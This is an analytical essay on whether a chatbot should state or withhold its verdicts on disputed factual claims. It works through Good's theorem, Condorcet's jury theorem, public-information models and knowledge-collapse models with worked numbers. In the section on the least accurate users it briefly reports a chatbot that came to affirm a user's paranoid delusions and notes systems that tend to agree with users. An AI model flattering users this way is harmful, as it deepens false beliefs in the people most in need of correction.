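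The condition that evidence must be free is harder to meet than it sounds. Getting the evidence must take no money or time and displace no other opportunities, but a verdict may take the place of other evidence. The Argument cites a Pew study of search behaviour in March 2025, in which people ended their browsing session 26% of the time after seeing an AI summary and 16% of the time without one. Someone who stops at a verdict that is right 65% of the time, when reading on would have brought them to 70% accuracy, ends up less accurate. The time saved could still make stopping sensible, but Good's theorem doesn't show that it does.

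Ahmed and Salow also describe a case in which free evidence misleads even a careful observer. An unmarked clock has one hand that can point in 60 directions, and a glance narrows its position to three neighbouring ones. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of those are even, so the evidence favours "even", which is false. Likewise, if the hand is at an even number, the glance favours "odd". The example depends on the observer not knowing exactly which three positions the glance has left open, so it has little bearing on a written verdict, where the reader can see what the chatbot said.

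Good's theorem is also hard to apply in practice because few people could put a single number on their confidence. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, the theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who is between 40% and 70% sure, under the plausible decision theories for such beliefs. However, *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends it to people who revise their beliefs on uncertain information.

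### When trust is misplaced

The assumption most likely to fail is that users know how reliable the chatbot is. Suppose the user who is 60% sure believes the chatbot is right 95% of the time, when it is actually right 55% of the time. The user then follows every verdict, and their accuracy drops from 60% to 55%. The table shows how often this user is right for each combination of the chatbot's actual reliability and the reliability the user assumes.

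| Chatbot's true accuracy | User thinks it is 55% | User thinks it is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 60% | 55% |
| 80% | 60% | 80% |

Only one combination of chatbot accuracy and user trust does harm. Users who trust the 80% accurate chatbot too much get as many answers right as users who trust it the right amount, but they become overconfident. If it says the county overcounted, they will be 93% sure of that when they should be 73% sure. Users who trust it too little miss a gain of 20 percentage points in accuracy, but they are no worse off than if it had stayed silent.

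In the two-answer case, a verdict lowers a person's expected accuracy only if the chatbot is less accurate than they are but they believe it is more accurate. They may believe this because they overrate the chatbot or underrate themselves. A user who is right 60% of the time but thinks their own view is no better than a coin toss will follow a chatbot that is right 55% of the time, even if they know its accuracy exactly. These results hold only on average, and a rational user with perfectly judged trust will still sometimes follow a false verdict, as Ahmed and Salow point out about a racing tip.

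*Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) finds that many incorrect ways of revising beliefs still leave people no worse off with some information than with none. For instance, someone who moves in the right direction but not far enough will change their answer only when a rational person would. People who overreact can be harmed and may not notice, since information can have a positive value for such a person "*only from her perspective*". The user who believes the 55%-accurate chatbot is 95% accurate expects to gain 35 percentage points but loses 5, so a survey asking whether the verdict was helpful would miss the harm.

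If users misjudge how much to trust a chatbot, it can tell them how reliable it is instead of staying silent. A user who is right 60% of the time should keep their own answer if they learn that the chatbot is right 55% of the time on similar claims. Blackwell's theorem implies that a verdict with an honest statement of confidence is at least as useful to a rational user as the verdict alone, since the user can ignore the statement.

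Labelling the less reliable verdicts may be worthwhile even when the chatbot is good overall. Suppose the chatbot is right 95% of the time on half the questions and 65% on the other half, and a user alone is right 70% of the time on both. If the chatbot stays silent, the user's accuracy remains 70%. Following every verdict raises it to 80%. If the chatbot labels the two groups, the user can follow it on the first and rely on their own judgement on the second, which raises their accuracy to 82.5%.

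This remedy requires a reliability figure that applies to the question asked. In the hotel-review experiment, quoting the AI's overall accuracy would have encouraged misplaced trust, because the AI did much worse on the reviews that participants saw. Users also have to act on the figure, and some may follow a confident-sounding answer whatever number appears beside it. If a company can't measure its chatbot's accuracy on a topic, or finds that users ignore the figure, withholding the chatbot's verdict becomes easier to defend.

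### Whether the least accurate users gain most

Another argument for stating is that verdicts help the least informed people most, because a − u is largest for them. Excessive trust in a chatbot is most dangerous for people who had good reasons for their own view, although one would expect it to hurt badly informed people most. Someone who is right half the time gains five percentage points of accuracy by blindly following a chatbot that is right 55% of the time, while someone who is right 90% of the time loses 35.

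This advantage shrinks if the least accurate users rarely defer to the AI, as in the earlier example of well-informed and poorly informed users. People who believe the ballot post may well distrust anything that agrees with the election office.

There is some evidence that chatbots can correct users' false beliefs. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which believers in conspiracy theories, including claims that the 2020 US election was stolen, durably revised their views after debating them with a chatbot. But those exchanges were long, and a two-sentence verdict may have much less effect.

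The same chatbot may also be less accurate for the users who most need correcting. Vox describes a man with paranoid delusions whose chatbot began to affirm them after months of conversation. A system that tends to agree with its users loses the most accuracy with those who start out most wrong, and testing it on neutral questions won't reveal this.

### Benefits to other people

True beliefs also help people who never asked the chatbot anything. Someone who correctly believes that a vaccine is safe may get vaccinated and protect a neighbour, and someone who learns that the county's count was sound may decide not to join a crowd outside the election office. Advocates can argue that the models undervalue verdicts by counting only their effect on the user's own beliefs.

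False beliefs affect other people too. Let a true belief be worth 1 to the believer and b to others, and let a false belief cost the believer c and others e. If everyone ends up either right or wrong, the expected gain from a verdict becomes:

N × d × (a − u) × (1 + b + c + e)

The last factor multiplies gains and losses equally, even if false beliefs harm others far more than true beliefs help them. Moving one person from a false belief to a true one gains 1 + b + c + e, and moving one person the other way loses the same amount. Benefits to others therefore make the choice matter more without changing which option is better, just as reach does.

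People who have suspended judgement can change this result, because moving them to a true belief gains only 1 + b and moving them to a false one loses c + e. The earlier break-even formula still works if (c + e)/(1 + b) replaces c. In the ballot case, the threshold was 0.675 with c at 1. If a true belief is worth 3 to others and a false one does them no extra harm, the threshold falls to 0.63, and a chatbot with 0.65 accuracy should state its verdict. If a true belief is worth 1 to others and a false one does them 5 units of harm, the threshold rises to about 0.71, and the same chatbot should withhold. Anyone using this argument has to say which of these cases fits the question.

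The formula assigns each false belief the same harm however many people share it, so it may overstate the value of stating a verdict. Users who are right about the ballots may notice a mistake and argue with those who are wrong, but few such users remain if a false verdict convinces nearly everyone. Vox similarly argues that experts' honest mistakes could become harder to detect or remedy if chatbots persuaded everyone to accept them.

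## The case for withholding when people decide together

Suppose the county's residents vote on whether to rerun the election. Each resident votes for a rerun if they believe the county overcounted, and against it otherwise. The result depends on which belief has a majority, so the number of true beliefs no longer measures what is at stake. A chatbot's verdict can make the average voter more accurate while making the majority less accurate. Someone can therefore argue for withholding the verdict while accepting that the chatbot is more accurate than its users.

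### Condorcet's jury theorem

The argument starts from a theorem that the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem applies when voters choose between two answers, each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the voters' errors are independent. Under these conditions, the chance that the majority is right rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

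In a very large group, the share of correct votes settles close to u, the accuracy of a single voter. If u is 0.6, about 60% of a million voters will be right, and chance almost never pushes that share below half. Even with only 1,001 such voters, the majority would be wrong less than once in a billion group votes. For the same reason, a large group is almost certain to be wrong when u is below one half.

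### A single adviser for everyone

When every voter consults the same chatbot, their judgements no longer meet the condition of independence. *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) introduced two models of voters whose judgements depend on one another. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) describes the one that became standard, the opinion leader model, as a group in which each voter copies one outside source with a fixed probability and otherwise judges alone. The 1989 paper assumed that the leader was exactly as competent as the voters. *Courts of many minds* (Spiekermann and Goodin, 2012) dropped that assumption, so the model can describe a chatbot that is more or less competent than its users.

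With a chatbot as the leader, the copying probability is d and the leader's competence is a. In a large group, the share of voters who are right is very close to:

- d + (1 − d)u if the AI is right
- (1 − d)u if the AI is wrong

When u is above one half, the first share is always a majority. The second is a majority only if:

d < 1 − 1/(2u)

| Voters' own accuracy (u) | Deference at which a wrong verdict takes over the majority |
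|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 |

When the share of voters who copy the AI is below the threshold, the majority of a large group is right whatever the AI says, so the verdict doesn't change the decision. Above the threshold, the majority is right exactly when the AI is right, so the group's accuracy equals the AI's accuracy, a. The threshold never exceeds one half, because once most voters copy the AI, their votes alone decide the result.

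Karge also gives a threshold that works for more than two answers and for voters of differing ability. A large group stays reliable while d is below Δ/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the margin by which voters are on average more likely to choose the true answer than any other. With two answers and no undecided voters, Δ is 2u − 1 and the formula reduces to the one above. In the ballot case, if the undecided don't vote, Δ is 0.35 (60% right minus 25% wrong) and the threshold is 0.26. Deference is 0.4, which is above the threshold, so the chatbot's verdict decides the vote. Stating the verdict adds an expected 20,000 true beliefs but cuts the majority's chance of being right from nearly 1 to 0.65.

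### A better adviser and a worse majority

The conflict is sharper when the AI is very accurate. Let u be 0.6, a 0.9 and d 0.5, with nobody undecided. Individual accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.75, since half the voters are now right 90% of the time and the other half are still right 60%. When the AI is right, 80% of voters choose the true answer, but only 30% do when it is wrong, so the majority fails on every question the AI gets wrong. The majority's accuracy therefore drops from nearly 1 to 0.9.

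This result depends on the size of the group. The table uses the same three numbers throughout.

| Number of voters | Majority right without a verdict | Majority right with a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 1,000,001 | nearly 1 | 0.90 |

A small committee is better off hearing the verdict, because it has too few members for their errors to cancel out. Withholding becomes better at about 40 voters. The number of people who decide together can therefore change whether stating the verdict helps or harms, although the number of users can't do this when each belief counts separately.

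The problem is that the AI receives too much weight. When votes are independent, the most accurate method of combining them weights each one by the logarithm of its odds of being right. An AI with odds of 9 to 1 should then count as much as about 5.4 voters with odds of 3 to 2. In a vote among a million people with d at 0.5, it determines about 500,000 votes. A group that could count the AI as five or six voters would lose nothing by hearing its verdict.

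A survey could easily miss the dependence that causes this. Karge translates the opinion leader model into ordinary statistics and finds that the covariance between any two voters is d²a(1 − a), however competent the voters are. In the example with d at 0.5, the correlation between two voters' chances of being right is only 0.12. If the leader is no better than the voters and u is 0.6, a correlation of 0.03 is enough to reach the threshold.

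### Groups that would otherwise be wrong

Suppose that u is 0.45, with a still at 0.9 and d at 0.5. Without the verdict, the majority in a large group is almost always wrong. If the AI states its verdict, 72.5% of voters are right when the AI is right, so the majority's accuracy rises from nearly 0 to 0.9. The AI can correct the majority with far less deference, as long as d exceeds (½ − u)/(1 − u), which here is only 0.09.

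Even an AI that is wrong more often than right would help this group. If a were 0.4, the verdict would lower the average voter's accuracy from 0.45 to 0.425 but raise the majority's from nearly 0 to 0.4. The verdict again has opposite effects on individual accuracy and the group's decision, but this time it improves the group's decision.

The case for withholding therefore depends heavily on whether u is above or below one half. With a million independent voters, the majority is almost certainly right if u is 0.51 and almost certainly wrong if it is 0.49. A company deciding how its chatbot should reply could rarely measure u that precisely, and u would differ from one question to the next.

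Estlund (1994), in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argued that deferring to opinion leaders can make both individuals and the group more competent without violating independence. Copying a common source therefore does not by itself prove harm.

### How many voters an AI must influence

In these formulas, d is a share of all voters, including those who never ask the chatbot. If a third of voters ask and half of those adopt its verdict, d is 0.17, just enough to reach the threshold when u is 0.6. Pew found that far fewer people, 8% of US adults, use chatbots for information about the 2026 midterms. Even if all of them adopted the same false verdict, and they were otherwise no better informed than other voters, it could change the majority only where u was between 0.50 and about 0.54.

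That estimate leaves out people who read AI summaries in search results and people who hear the verdict from a friend. Still, it suggests that a single chatbot could currently overturn a correct majority only on questions that divide the public almost evenly. The risk grows with the share of voters who ask. A chatbot with a million users poses much less risk in a country of 200 million voters than in a city of two million.

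Users' ability to reject mistakes also raises the threshold. If people accept true and false verdicts at different rates, the share who are right after a false verdict is u(1 − f), where u is the share who would be right without the AI and f is the rate at which people accept wrong advice. A majority is still right if f is below 1 − 1/(2u), however often people accept correct advice. With the f of 0.20 that Berger and colleagues reported, a majority is still right after the AI makes a mistake if u is 0.7 but not if u is 0.6. These figures assume that every voter sees the verdict.

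### When rational voters defer too much

Good's theorem shows that free evidence can't lower a rational person's expected payoff, but this result doesn't extend to groups. *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) treats an opinion leader as a source of information and concludes that the jury theorem can fail if the leader's opinions are reliable.

For example, suppose every voter is right 60% of the time and knows it. If the chatbot is right 55% of the time, each voter who wants to hold a true belief ignores it, and the majority of a large group is almost always right. If the chatbot is right 65% of the time, each voter gains five percentage points of accuracy by following it. But everyone then casts the same vote, so the majority is right only 65% of the time.

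Voters could avoid the loss by believing the chatbot but voting on their own evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar strategy among jurors, who sometimes vote against their beliefs because they all want a correct verdict. It also lists reasons to doubt that real voters behave this way. Many couldn't work out the strategy, and others care about voting sincerely. Someone who has just read that the county did not overcount is unlikely to ignore that when voting.

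### Voters already share their mistakes

The strongest reply to the case for withholding is that voters' errors were never independent. People who watch the same television channel or support the same party tend to be wrong about the same things. A secret ballot stops them from copying each other's votes, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, common causes can still make their votes agree. Its examples include misleading witness reports, a shared method of reasoning and a noisy room.

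Restricting the theorem to questions with the same shared evidence might well make voters' remaining errors independent, but on some of those questions the evidence will mislead most people. In those cases, u is below one half and the majority is nearly always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a tension between independence and competence, because the facts that make one assumption plausible make the other implausible.

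Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a jury theorem with weaker assumptions, under which large groups are more accurate than small ones but still fallible. As a group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the shared evidence favours the truth, plus half the probability that it favours neither answer. Adding voters who have all seen the same misleading video therefore doesn't make the group more accurate.

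The unaided majority is right with probability m. Once deference is high enough for the AI to decide the vote, withholding is better for the group if m is higher than the AI's accuracy, a, and stating is better if m is lower. Under the jury theorem, m is close to 1, which is why it seemed that even a 90% accurate AI could only do damage.

Suppose that, in the central example, the shared evidence points towards the truth on two-thirds of disputed questions and misleads voters on the rest. Voters are right 70% of the time on the first kind and 40% on the second, so u still averages 0.6. Without a verdict, the majority in a large group is right on the first kind and wrong on the second, so m is 0.67. The AI is right 90% of the time on both kinds.

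| Deference (d) | Average voter's accuracy | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (verdict withheld) | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

With d at 0.5, the verdict now raises the majority's accuracy by 23 percentage points, although u, a and d are the same as when it lowered accuracy by 10. Moderate deference, with d at 0.2, raises accuracy even more, because enough people follow the AI to correct the majority where the evidence misleads, but too few to overturn it where the evidence is sound. The group is then wrong only if the evidence misleads and the AI is also wrong.

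Party loyalty can lower m further. Imagine that 55% of voters support one party and 45% another, that each party's media give opposite answers, and that all supporters believe their own side. If the larger party is right on half of such questions, the unaided majority is right half the time, no matter how many people vote. An AI that persuades more than 9% of voters on each side to switch to its answer decides the result, and the majority is then right more often if the AI is right more than half the time. But such loyal supporters may be the least willing to switch.

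This reply is weaker if the AI learned from the same misleading sources. At the extreme, the AI is wrong on exactly the questions that mislead the public. Then a and m are both 0.67, and stating the verdict doesn't change the majority's accuracy, however much people defer to it. If the AI also makes mistakes on other questions, a falls below m and withholding is better for the group.

Researchers could estimate m by checking old polls on factual disputes that have since been settled to see how often most people had the right answer. If m were 0.95, a 90% accurate chatbot would lower the group's accuracy by five percentage points, which its defenders might accept if individuals were better informed. But m is unlikely to be that high for disputed questions, since many are disputed because a misleading story has reached a large part of the public.

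### The parallel with public information

Economists have debated a similar question about central bank announcements. In *Social Value of Public Information*, Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin (2002) modelled people who each choose a number and want it close to both an unknown true value and the numbers others choose. Everyone sees the same public signal, and each person also has a private one.

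The model needs three quantities. The weight people put on matching one another is r, between 0 and 1. The precision of the public signal is α and that of each private signal is β, where precision is 1 divided by the average squared error. People lean on the public signal more than its precision justifies, because it also helps them predict what others will choose. Their average squared distance from the truth is:

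[α + (1 − r)²β] / [α + (1 − r)β]²

Morris and Shin measured welfare by this distance alone, because the gains and losses from matching cancel out across people. A slightly more precise public signal makes people less accurate if r is above one half and:

β/α > 1/[(2r − 1)(1 − r)]

Lars Svensson (2006) replied in a comment on their paper that the right-hand side is never less than 8, the value it takes when r is 0.75. Private information must therefore be at least eight times as precise as public information before improving the public signal does harm, which Svensson considered unlikely in practice. He concluded that the model actually supports openness.

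The figure of eight applies to small improvements in a signal that people already receive. A chatbot that either states or withholds its verdict makes an all-or-nothing choice, and the condition for withholding to be better is less demanding. Without a public signal, the average squared error is 1/β, so withholding is better whenever α is below (2r − 1)β. If r is 0.75, this means private signals must be more than twice as precise as the public one. With β at 4 and α at 1, the public signal raises the average squared error from 0.25 to about 0.31. Svensson also made the all-or-nothing comparison and noted that people are better off with the public signal than without it when public and private signals are equally precise.

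Part of this carries over to AI verdicts. Someone who wants to agree with friends, and knows they all use the same chatbot, has a reason to adopt its verdict regardless of its accuracy. If many people think this way, deference will be higher than a and u alone would justify.

But most people who check a claim about ballots probably care more about the answer than about matching others. Few of them will have private information twice as good as the chatbot's. The economic model therefore gives little support for withholding verdicts from ordinary users on factual questions.

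Svensson's reply doesn't defeat the argument about voting, because an election combines people's private signals and nothing in Morris and Shin's model does. A single voter who is right 60% of the time is much less reliable than a 90% accurate AI, but the majority of a million such voters is far more reliable than the AI if their errors are independent. The voting argument also works when nobody wants to match anyone else. Its weak point is the assumption that voters' errors are independent.

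### Several AI advisers

If the danger is that everyone copies one source, having several sources might remove that danger. In the central example, u is 0.6, a is 0.9 and d is 0.5. Suppose the deferring voters are now divided equally among three AIs whose errors are independent. About 63% of all voters choose the true answer if two of the AIs are right, and about 47% do if only one is. The majority is therefore right whenever at least two AIs are, which happens 97.2% of the time. With seven AIs, the majority is right 99.98% of the time. The average voter's accuracy stays at 0.75 in both cases.

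A single service could instead ask all three AIs and report their majority answer. The voters' decision would again be right 97.2% of the time, but the average voter's accuracy would rise from 0.75 to about 0.79, because those who deferred would now follow a source with an accuracy of 0.972.

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calls a panel of AI advisers visibly split if at least two advisers are on each side. Adding independent advisers who are each right more than half the time makes the majority more reliable but also makes a split more likely. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet the user sees a split in about 61% of cases.

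As the panel grows, the probability of a visible split and the probability of a correct majority both approach 1, at rates that depend on the advisers' accuracy. If each of K advisers is right with probability p, the chance of near-unanimity shrinks roughly like pᴷ, and the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like [4p(1 − p)]^(K/2). The two rates are equal when p² = 4p(1 − p), which gives p = 0.8. A correct majority is always more likely than a visible split if p is at least 0.8, but at lower accuracy a split becomes more likely once the panel is large enough.

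| Accuracy of each adviser | Panel size at which a split first becomes as likely as a correct majority |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 6 |
| 0.70 | 14 |
| 0.75 | 32 |
| 0.80 or more | never |

A panel often splits and still has a correct majority, so passing this point doesn't mean the panel has failed. Someone who sees eight AIs say the county did not overcount and six say it did may still conclude that nobody knows. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if each adviser has an accuracy of 0.7, the majority in an eight-to-six split is right 84.5% of the time. Before anyone sees the votes, the figure for a 14-member panel is 93.8%. It is reasonable for a user to trust the answer a little less after a close vote, but dismissing it discards good evidence.

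In an election, some doubt of this kind could be useful. A single confident verdict pushes all its readers in the same direction, while a visible split may lead some to rely on their own judgement. That lowers d, perhaps enough that the AIs can no longer overturn a correct majority. A lower d would be a disadvantage where most voters are misinformed and only the AIs could correct them.

These benefits require advisers to make different mistakes, and AI systems trained on similar text may not. Sasahara and colleagues cite an audit in which nine leading models judging other models' answers amounted to only about two independent votes. In their own simulations of 14 advisers, each 70% accurate, correlated errors made visible splits rarer but unanimous mistakes much more common. Independent advisers would all be wrong about once in 20 million questions, compared with about once in 2,000 when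 the correlation in the underlying statistical model was 0.2 and about once in 66 when it was 0.5.

The same problem limits how much an electorate gains from using several chatbots. If the three AIs in the voting example always made the same mistakes, the majority's accuracy would fall from 0.972 to 0.9. If they all failed together on 5% of questions and otherwise erred independently, with each still right 90% of the time overall, the majority's accuracy would be about 0.94. A country whose voters use five brands of chatbot may therefore have far fewer than five independent advisers, and a voter who checks one brand against another could mistake a shared error for confirmation.

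## The case for withholding when answers change how people learn

The calculations so far treat the chatbot's accuracy, a, and its users' own accuracy, u, as fixed, but both could fall as people come to rely on verdicts. Someone who always asks a chatbot whether a post is true gets less practice at judging posts. The websites they would otherwise have visited lose readers and contributors, and if the next version of the chatbot is trained on those websites, it may be less accurate. So even if each verdict helps the people who read it, a policy of giving verdicts could leave everyone less accurate a few years later.

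### Adding erosion to the calculation

Suppose that a policy of stating verdicts lowers users' unaided accuracy from u to u − e. (Here e stands for this erosion, and no longer for harm to other people.) The share 1 − d who keep their own answers are then less accurate by e. Compared with never having given verdicts, the gain per person therefore falls from d(a − u) to:

d(a − u) − (1 − d)e

Stating stops paying when e exceeds:

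d(a − u)/(1 − d)

The table uses an AI accuracy of 0.85 and a baseline of 0.65.

| Deference (d) | Gain before any erosion | Share relying on their own judgement | Erosion that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 points | 50% | 20 points |
| 0.2 | 4 points | 80% | 5 points |

Low deference makes erosion matter more because fewer people benefit from the verdicts and more people depend on the judgement that has got worse.

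However, people who rarely follow the chatbot keep practising, so low deference probably means less erosion. If erosion is proportional to deference, then e = kd, where k is the accuracy users would lose if they deferred every time. Stating the verdict is then better than withholding it as long as k is below (a − u)/(1 − d), which is 40 points when d is 0.5 and 25 points when d is 0.2. Low deference still strengthens the case for withholding, but by much less than in the table.

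Erosion can also affect people who never use the chatbot. If most members of a public forum move to private chats, anyone who still relies on the forum will find less there. A chatbot with a billion users might empty a forum this way, though one with a thousand couldn't. Reach therefore matters to this argument, because e may grow with N.

A company could easily miss the damage. Suppose d is 0.2 and users' unaided accuracy has already fallen from 65% to 55%. If the company gives verdicts to half its users and withholds them from the other half, 61% of the first group and 55% of the second will be right. The verdicts will appear to add six points, up from four before the decline, even though 65% of users would have been right if the chatbot had never given verdicts. Withholding them now would lower accuracy at first and would help only if users regained their skill.

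If the chatbot's accuracy also falls, by g, the gain shrinks by a further dg. With d at 0.5, a 10-point fall in both the users' accuracy and the chatbot's cancels the original 10-point gain.

### How shared knowledge could collapse

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model why people might stop producing knowledge that everyone needs. Each person in the model has to estimate one fact that matters to everybody and another about their own case. A doctor, for example, needs to know how a disease works and what is wrong with a particular patient. Knowing the patient's symptoms is useless without understanding the disease.

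Working on a case teaches a doctor about the patient and also adds a little to what all doctors know. The doctor does all the work but gains almost nothing personally from that addition, and so ignores it when deciding how hard to work. Good AI advice about the patient reduces how much the doctor gains from working. More shared knowledge has the opposite effect, because it makes whatever the doctor learns about the patient more useful.

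Shared knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. Let X be the precision of what the community knows now (1 divided by the average squared error, as before), R the precision that everyone's effort adds, and V the variance of the changes between one period and the next. The precision in the next period is:

1 / [V + 1/(X + R)]

If V is 0.1 and R is 5, the precision of shared knowledge, X, settles at 5. If good AI advice halves R, X would settle at about 3.9. But a lower X makes effort less rewarding, so R falls again, which lowers X further.

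Whether this spiral stops depends on the elasticity of effort, meaning the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. The critical value is 4, at which halving the reward cuts effort to a sixteenth. When X is close to zero, keeping it from shrinking takes effort proportional to X², while the reward for effort is proportional to √X. The effort people make is proportional to √X raised to the power of the elasticity, so if the elasticity is above 4, effort falls faster than X² and the remaining knowledge disappears.

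With an elasticity below 4, more accurate AI advice lowers shared knowledge, but some survives at any finite accuracy. With an elasticity above 4, a community that starts above a tipping point keeps a high level of shared knowledge, and one that starts below it loses all of it. More accurate AI raises the tipping point and lowers the high level until the two meet at a threshold accuracy. Beyond that threshold, shared knowledge collapses to zero wherever it started.

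People's welfare therefore peaks at an intermediate AI accuracy, which MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) calls a "sweet spot". At first, better advice improves decisions more than the loss of shared knowledge harms them. As accuracy rises, each further improvement helps less, while each further loss of shared knowledge does more damage. The peak always comes before the collapse threshold, but it can be close. For a community that pools knowledge on a very large scale, with an elasticity of 5, the best accuracy is about five-sixths of that threshold.

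In the model, better pooling of human knowledge, such as through forums or professional networks, always raises welfare. The same effort produces more shared knowledge, which makes effort more rewarding. Better pooling also raises the collapse threshold, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the scale of pooling when that scale is large. A community that pools the findings of 1,000 people would need to pool those of roughly a million to tolerate an AI twice as precise.

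Under the policy derived from the model, a regulator would first suppress all AI advice until shared knowledge had recovered to a safe level, then permanently cap the accuracy of the advice by adding random noise. For a chatbot that answers factual questions, adding noise would mean deliberately giving some false verdicts. Withholding some verdicts would also preserve people's reason to investigate, without misleading anyone.

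### When an AI learns from beliefs it helped to form

Even if people investigate as much as before, a chatbot could distort what they learn from one another. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a model of belief averaging that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Each person starts with one noisy estimate of an unknown number. In every round, they replace their estimate with a weighted average of other people's, giving more weight to those they trust or hear from most. Under mild conditions, everyone eventually settles on the same number. The best possible result is the plain average of all the first estimates, and the "learning gap" is the distance between that average and the number the group settles on.

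The researchers add an AI aggregator, a system that combines people's current beliefs and reports the result back to them. Each group's share of the aggregator's training determines how much its beliefs count, and people differ in how much they rely on the result. The aggregator then learns again from beliefs that its earlier reports have shaped.

Suppose two communities disagree about how many postal ballots arrived late. Initial estimates average 3,000 in the larger community and 6,000 in the smaller, which is half the size. The average across everyone is 4,000. If people are ten times as likely to be linked to someone in their own community as to someone in the other, simple averaging settles on about 3,670. The larger community has more influence than its share of the population because its members hear mostly from each other.

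Now add a chatbot to which the larger community gives 5% of the weight in forming its beliefs and the smaller community 80%. In each round, a fast-updating chatbot takes 90% of its new answer from current beliefs and a slow one takes 1%. The formula for the final consensus gives these results:

| | Two-thirds of training from the larger community | 90% of training from the larger community |
|---|---|---|
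| Fast updating | 3,450 | 3,290 |
| Slow updating | 3,950 | 3,300 |

When training is proportional to population, the fast chatbot leaves people further from 4,000 than they would be without it, while the slow one brings them very close. The slow chatbot keeps repeating a summary of what people thought before they had influenced each other much, whereas the fast one mostly repeats current opinion, including the part it helped to create.

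Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two communities, across a range of segregation levels and every degree of reliance on the AI. If the AI updates slowly enough, there is a range of training weights that improves learning in every case, but above a certain updating speed no such range exists. The result assumes that someone chooses the weights well. In the right-hand column of the table, slow updating barely helps because the chatbot preserves a summary that already favours the larger community.

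Choosing the weights is hard. If one community is twice as large as the other and both rely on the AI equally, taking more than 80% of the training from the larger one always makes learning worse. If people rely on the AI only a little, giving the smaller community most of the weight helps at moderate levels of segregation but does harm when segregation is very low or very high.

The model also compares a single global aggregator with local ones, using two topics and two communities that each have first-hand information about one topic. Each topic's local aggregator learns only from the community that knows the topic, and that community relies on the aggregator more than the other community does. These local systems improve learning on both topics compared with having no AI. Replacing them with one global system that uses the same training weights for both topics worsens learning on at least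 one, because weights that favour the experts on one topic neglect the experts on the other.

Feedback can also damage AI systems directly, because systems that learn from the output of earlier versions can lose accuracy and variety, a problem researchers call model collapse. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann and Akçay (2026) note that AI-written text is already common in Wikipedia, news articles and scientific papers, so future systems will learn from a mixture of human and AI writing. In their model, people choose between doing a task themselves, using AI and not doing it at all. How much AI harms them depends on how severe model collapse is and how strong their reasons were for doing the task without AI.

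### How well these models fit disputed facts

The knowledge-collapse model fits advice such as a diagnosis or an investment plan better than it fits verdicts. In its main version, the AI tells people about their own cases and nothing about the facts they all share. A verdict on the county's ballots concerns a fact that is the same for everyone. If the chatbot only passes on what officials and reporters have found, it pools human knowledge, which always helps in this model.

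The pessimistic result can still apply if people who check a claim themselves produce something others can use. A reader might compare the post with the official figures, notice that it relies on an old voter roll and explain this on a forum. Few of the million people who ask about the ballots would do this, but reporters and officials also need readers to justify their work. If those readers rely on the AI's verdict instead, nobody may be checking the county's records at the next election.

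Two extensions of the model weaken its conclusion without reversing it. If the AI also improves pooling, shared knowledge still vanishes as the AI's accuracy rises without limit, unless pooling improves quickly enough to compensate. If the AI produces new knowledge, as it can with checkable mathematical proofs, shared knowledge never falls to zero, although better personal advice still reduces it. Disputed facts fall somewhere between these two cases, because a chatbot can search records but can't, for example, count the ballots in an election.

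Acemoglu and colleagues describe their analysis as "purely theoretical", and the Stone Center released it as a working paper without peer review. A reply, *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026), points out that the analysis doesn't estimate how strongly effort responds to AI, although the risk of collapse depends on this. The reply also argues that people may redirect the effort they save. Shared knowledge could grow if, for example, someone who no longer has to check viral posts spends the time investigating the county's budget.

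The averaging model has different limits. Nobody in it learns anything new after the first round, whereas a recount of the ballots would provide evidence from outside both the public and the chatbot. A chatbot that reads official records also does more than average people's opinions. The model compares having an AI aggregator with having none, rather than stating a verdict with withholding it. Even a chatbot that withholds its verdict could influence later systems, which would learn from its even-handed lists of views if people copied them onto the web.

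### Evidence on later unaided accuracy

There is some evidence that people contribute less to shared sources once they have chatbots. Kallel and El Louadi cite a 2024 study in which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues examined Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms. Programmers may have moved the same reasoning to private chats or company wikis, so the fall doesn't prove that they know less. It also doesn't directly measure their accuracy.

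Experiments can measure accuracy more directly, by testing people after they stop using the AI. In the month-long study *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether news items were real or fake before, during and after conversations with a chatbot. Among the 67 people who completed all three sessions, accuracy was about 21 points higher with the chatbot's help. But their accuracy on new items that they judged alone right after using it fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last. Almost all of the decline was on fake items.

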